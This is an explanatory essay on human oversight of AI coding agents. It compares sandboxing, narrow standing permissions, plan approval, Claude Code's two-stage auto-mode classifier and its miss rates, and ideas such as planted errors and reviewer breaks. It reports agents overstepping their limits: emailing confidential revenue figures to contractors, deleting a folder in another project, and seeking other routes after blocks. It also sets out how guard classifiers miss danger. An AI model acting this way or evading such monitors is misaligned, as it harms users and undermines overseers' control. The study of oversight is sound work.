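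Those 32 prompts should be more worth reading, since each one is about a step outside the limits. But the 84% figure is based on the number of prompts, not on how carefully people read the remaining ones. The agent can still damage anything inside the isolated space, including the project it is working on. In a later post on auto mode, Anthropic called sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability.

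Developers can also grant standing permissions, but these are often much too broad. Someone who tells an agent that it may always send email has allowed any message to anyone. Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, a tool that offers narrower permissions (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026). If an agent asks to search a folder of sales documents, the user can allow all searches in that folder, but a search of her whole home directory will bring up a new prompt.

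Sixteen people tried ConLeash on three recorded tasks and ordinary prompts offering "allow", "deny" or "always allow" on three others. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request. In one, it sent a project update to a client as asked and then emailed confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's actions go ahead without a prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. Li and colleagues don't report how often participants refused the actions that went beyond the request, so the experiment measured convenience and preference rather than judgement.

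They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 actions. By their definition, 291 of these went beyond what the user had already authorised. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291, and Claude Code's auto mode blocked 6. Much of the gap comes from that definition, because ConLeash checks for any step outside earlier permissions while auto mode checks for dangerous actions. But in one session, auto mode allowed an agent working in one project to delete a folder in another, treating this as an ordinary file operation. To catch such cases, ConLeash would have to ask the developer about roughly one action in five.

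Approving a whole plan also reduces prompts, and the request comes before the work starts, when an interruption should do little harm. But a plan to tidy up a database can be sound even if one of the commands that carry it out is not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Researchers would have to compare the damage agents do under plan approval and under step-by-step approval to test this remedy.

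### A second model that answers first

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary actions, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

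| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In signal detection terms, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the full system is better at distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones, but its criterion also shifts strongly towards allowing actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

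In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user then gets a prompt when the agent has been repeatedly trying things it shouldn't, and she may not have looked at the session for an hour.

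### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model then graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

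This is the only comparison here that covers real damage, but it isn't a fair trial because auto mode was optional at the time. Cautious users, or users with low-risk work, may have been more likely to choose one mode than the other.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones, then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automatic ones would involve serious harm. Auto mode would look safer in the published percentages even though slightly more of its sessions involved serious harm. Anthropic did not publish the real numbers, which could just as easily favour auto mode by more than the percentages suggest.

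Users can write rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but manual mode follows them, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody saw, rather than from people misjudging prompts. The grader was also a model and may have missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

A fair trial would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions, flagged or not. Anthropic could have run one when it changed the default by switching accounts over on randomly chosen dates.

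### What people lose when agents ask less

The main objection to all these ways of reducing prompts is that people know less about what the AI is doing. The developer at least learns that the backend agent is changing the database when she has to approve it manually, but with a filter she may find out only when something goes wrong. She may also lose touch with the code, as some ParallelPilot users felt they did.

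She also comes to depend on the filter. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a model can't replace the user's judgement, because users' requests are imprecise and often leave out what matters most. They add that an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that guards it. As evidence, they point out that all 21 products they examined in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions. This evidence is weaker now, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users four months later. Wang, Li and Tian also criticise the alternatives, noting that standing permissions get wider with every click on "always allow" and nothing narrows them again.

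But prompts inform people only if they read them, and most of Anthropic's hired testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of them dangerous. At the error rates in the table above, the full classifier would stop about 4 of the 5, along with 4 harmless actions. If the developer saw only those 8 requests, half would be dangerous, and she would have good reason to read each one. If she saw all 1,000, only 1 in 200 would be dangerous, and she would have to stop all 5 to do better than the classifier. Turan's reviewer capacity model, which assumes that reviewers tire, supports the same conclusion.

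This reply is convincing when applied to people who approve almost everything, but much less so for those who read carefully. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action. The reply also leaves out how months of working with a filter affect a developer's skill and knowledge of the code, which none of these trials lasted long enough to measure.

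Part of the conflict arises because an approval prompt both informs the developer and requires a decision from her. She could instead get the information from a list of completed changes that she reads between tasks. A similar list worked well in the naval monitoring experiment. She would not have to make 200 decisions, but she would learn of a harmful change only after the agent had made it.

### Planted errors, breaks and rotation

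If a filter leaves a reviewer with little to do, her employer may have to find other ways to keep her attentive. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work, enforcing breaks and rotating reviewers between tasks. They did not test these ideas, and the evidence from studies of people differs greatly among the three.

Planted errors work well as a measurement, as Anthropic's test with a planted command showed. Signal detection theory predicts that they also make people more careful. In the earlier example, the best strategy for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 stops 17% of dangerous requests when 1 in 500 is dangerous. If her employer adds nine convincing fakes to every 500 requests, about 1 in 50 will be either dangerous or fake, and her best strategy stops 58% of the dangerous ones. She would also refuse about 18 harmless requests in every 500 instead of 1. This assumes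 that she can't recognise the fakes and minds missing one as much as missing a real danger.

Some laboratory evidence supports this. Wolfe's group later found that people spotted more rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Planted errors would also give reviewers of agents' work feedback they normally lack, by showing them what they had missed. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to rate staff instead of helping them.

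Breaks have more direct support. They helped the students in Vance and colleagues' phone-warning experiment and the participants in Ariga and Lleras's study. But neither study involved people whose AI agents kept working during the break. Such people might return to a longer queue and a session they no longer recognise.

Rotation has the weakest evidence for this kind of work. A fresh reviewer is less likely to be tired or used to the prompts, but she doesn't know what the previous reviewer was worried about. Researchers could test this by having pairs of developers swap agent sessions every half hour and planting errors whose only clues appeared before the swap. They could then compare how many errors these developers catch with how many other developers catch when they keep the same sessions throughout.
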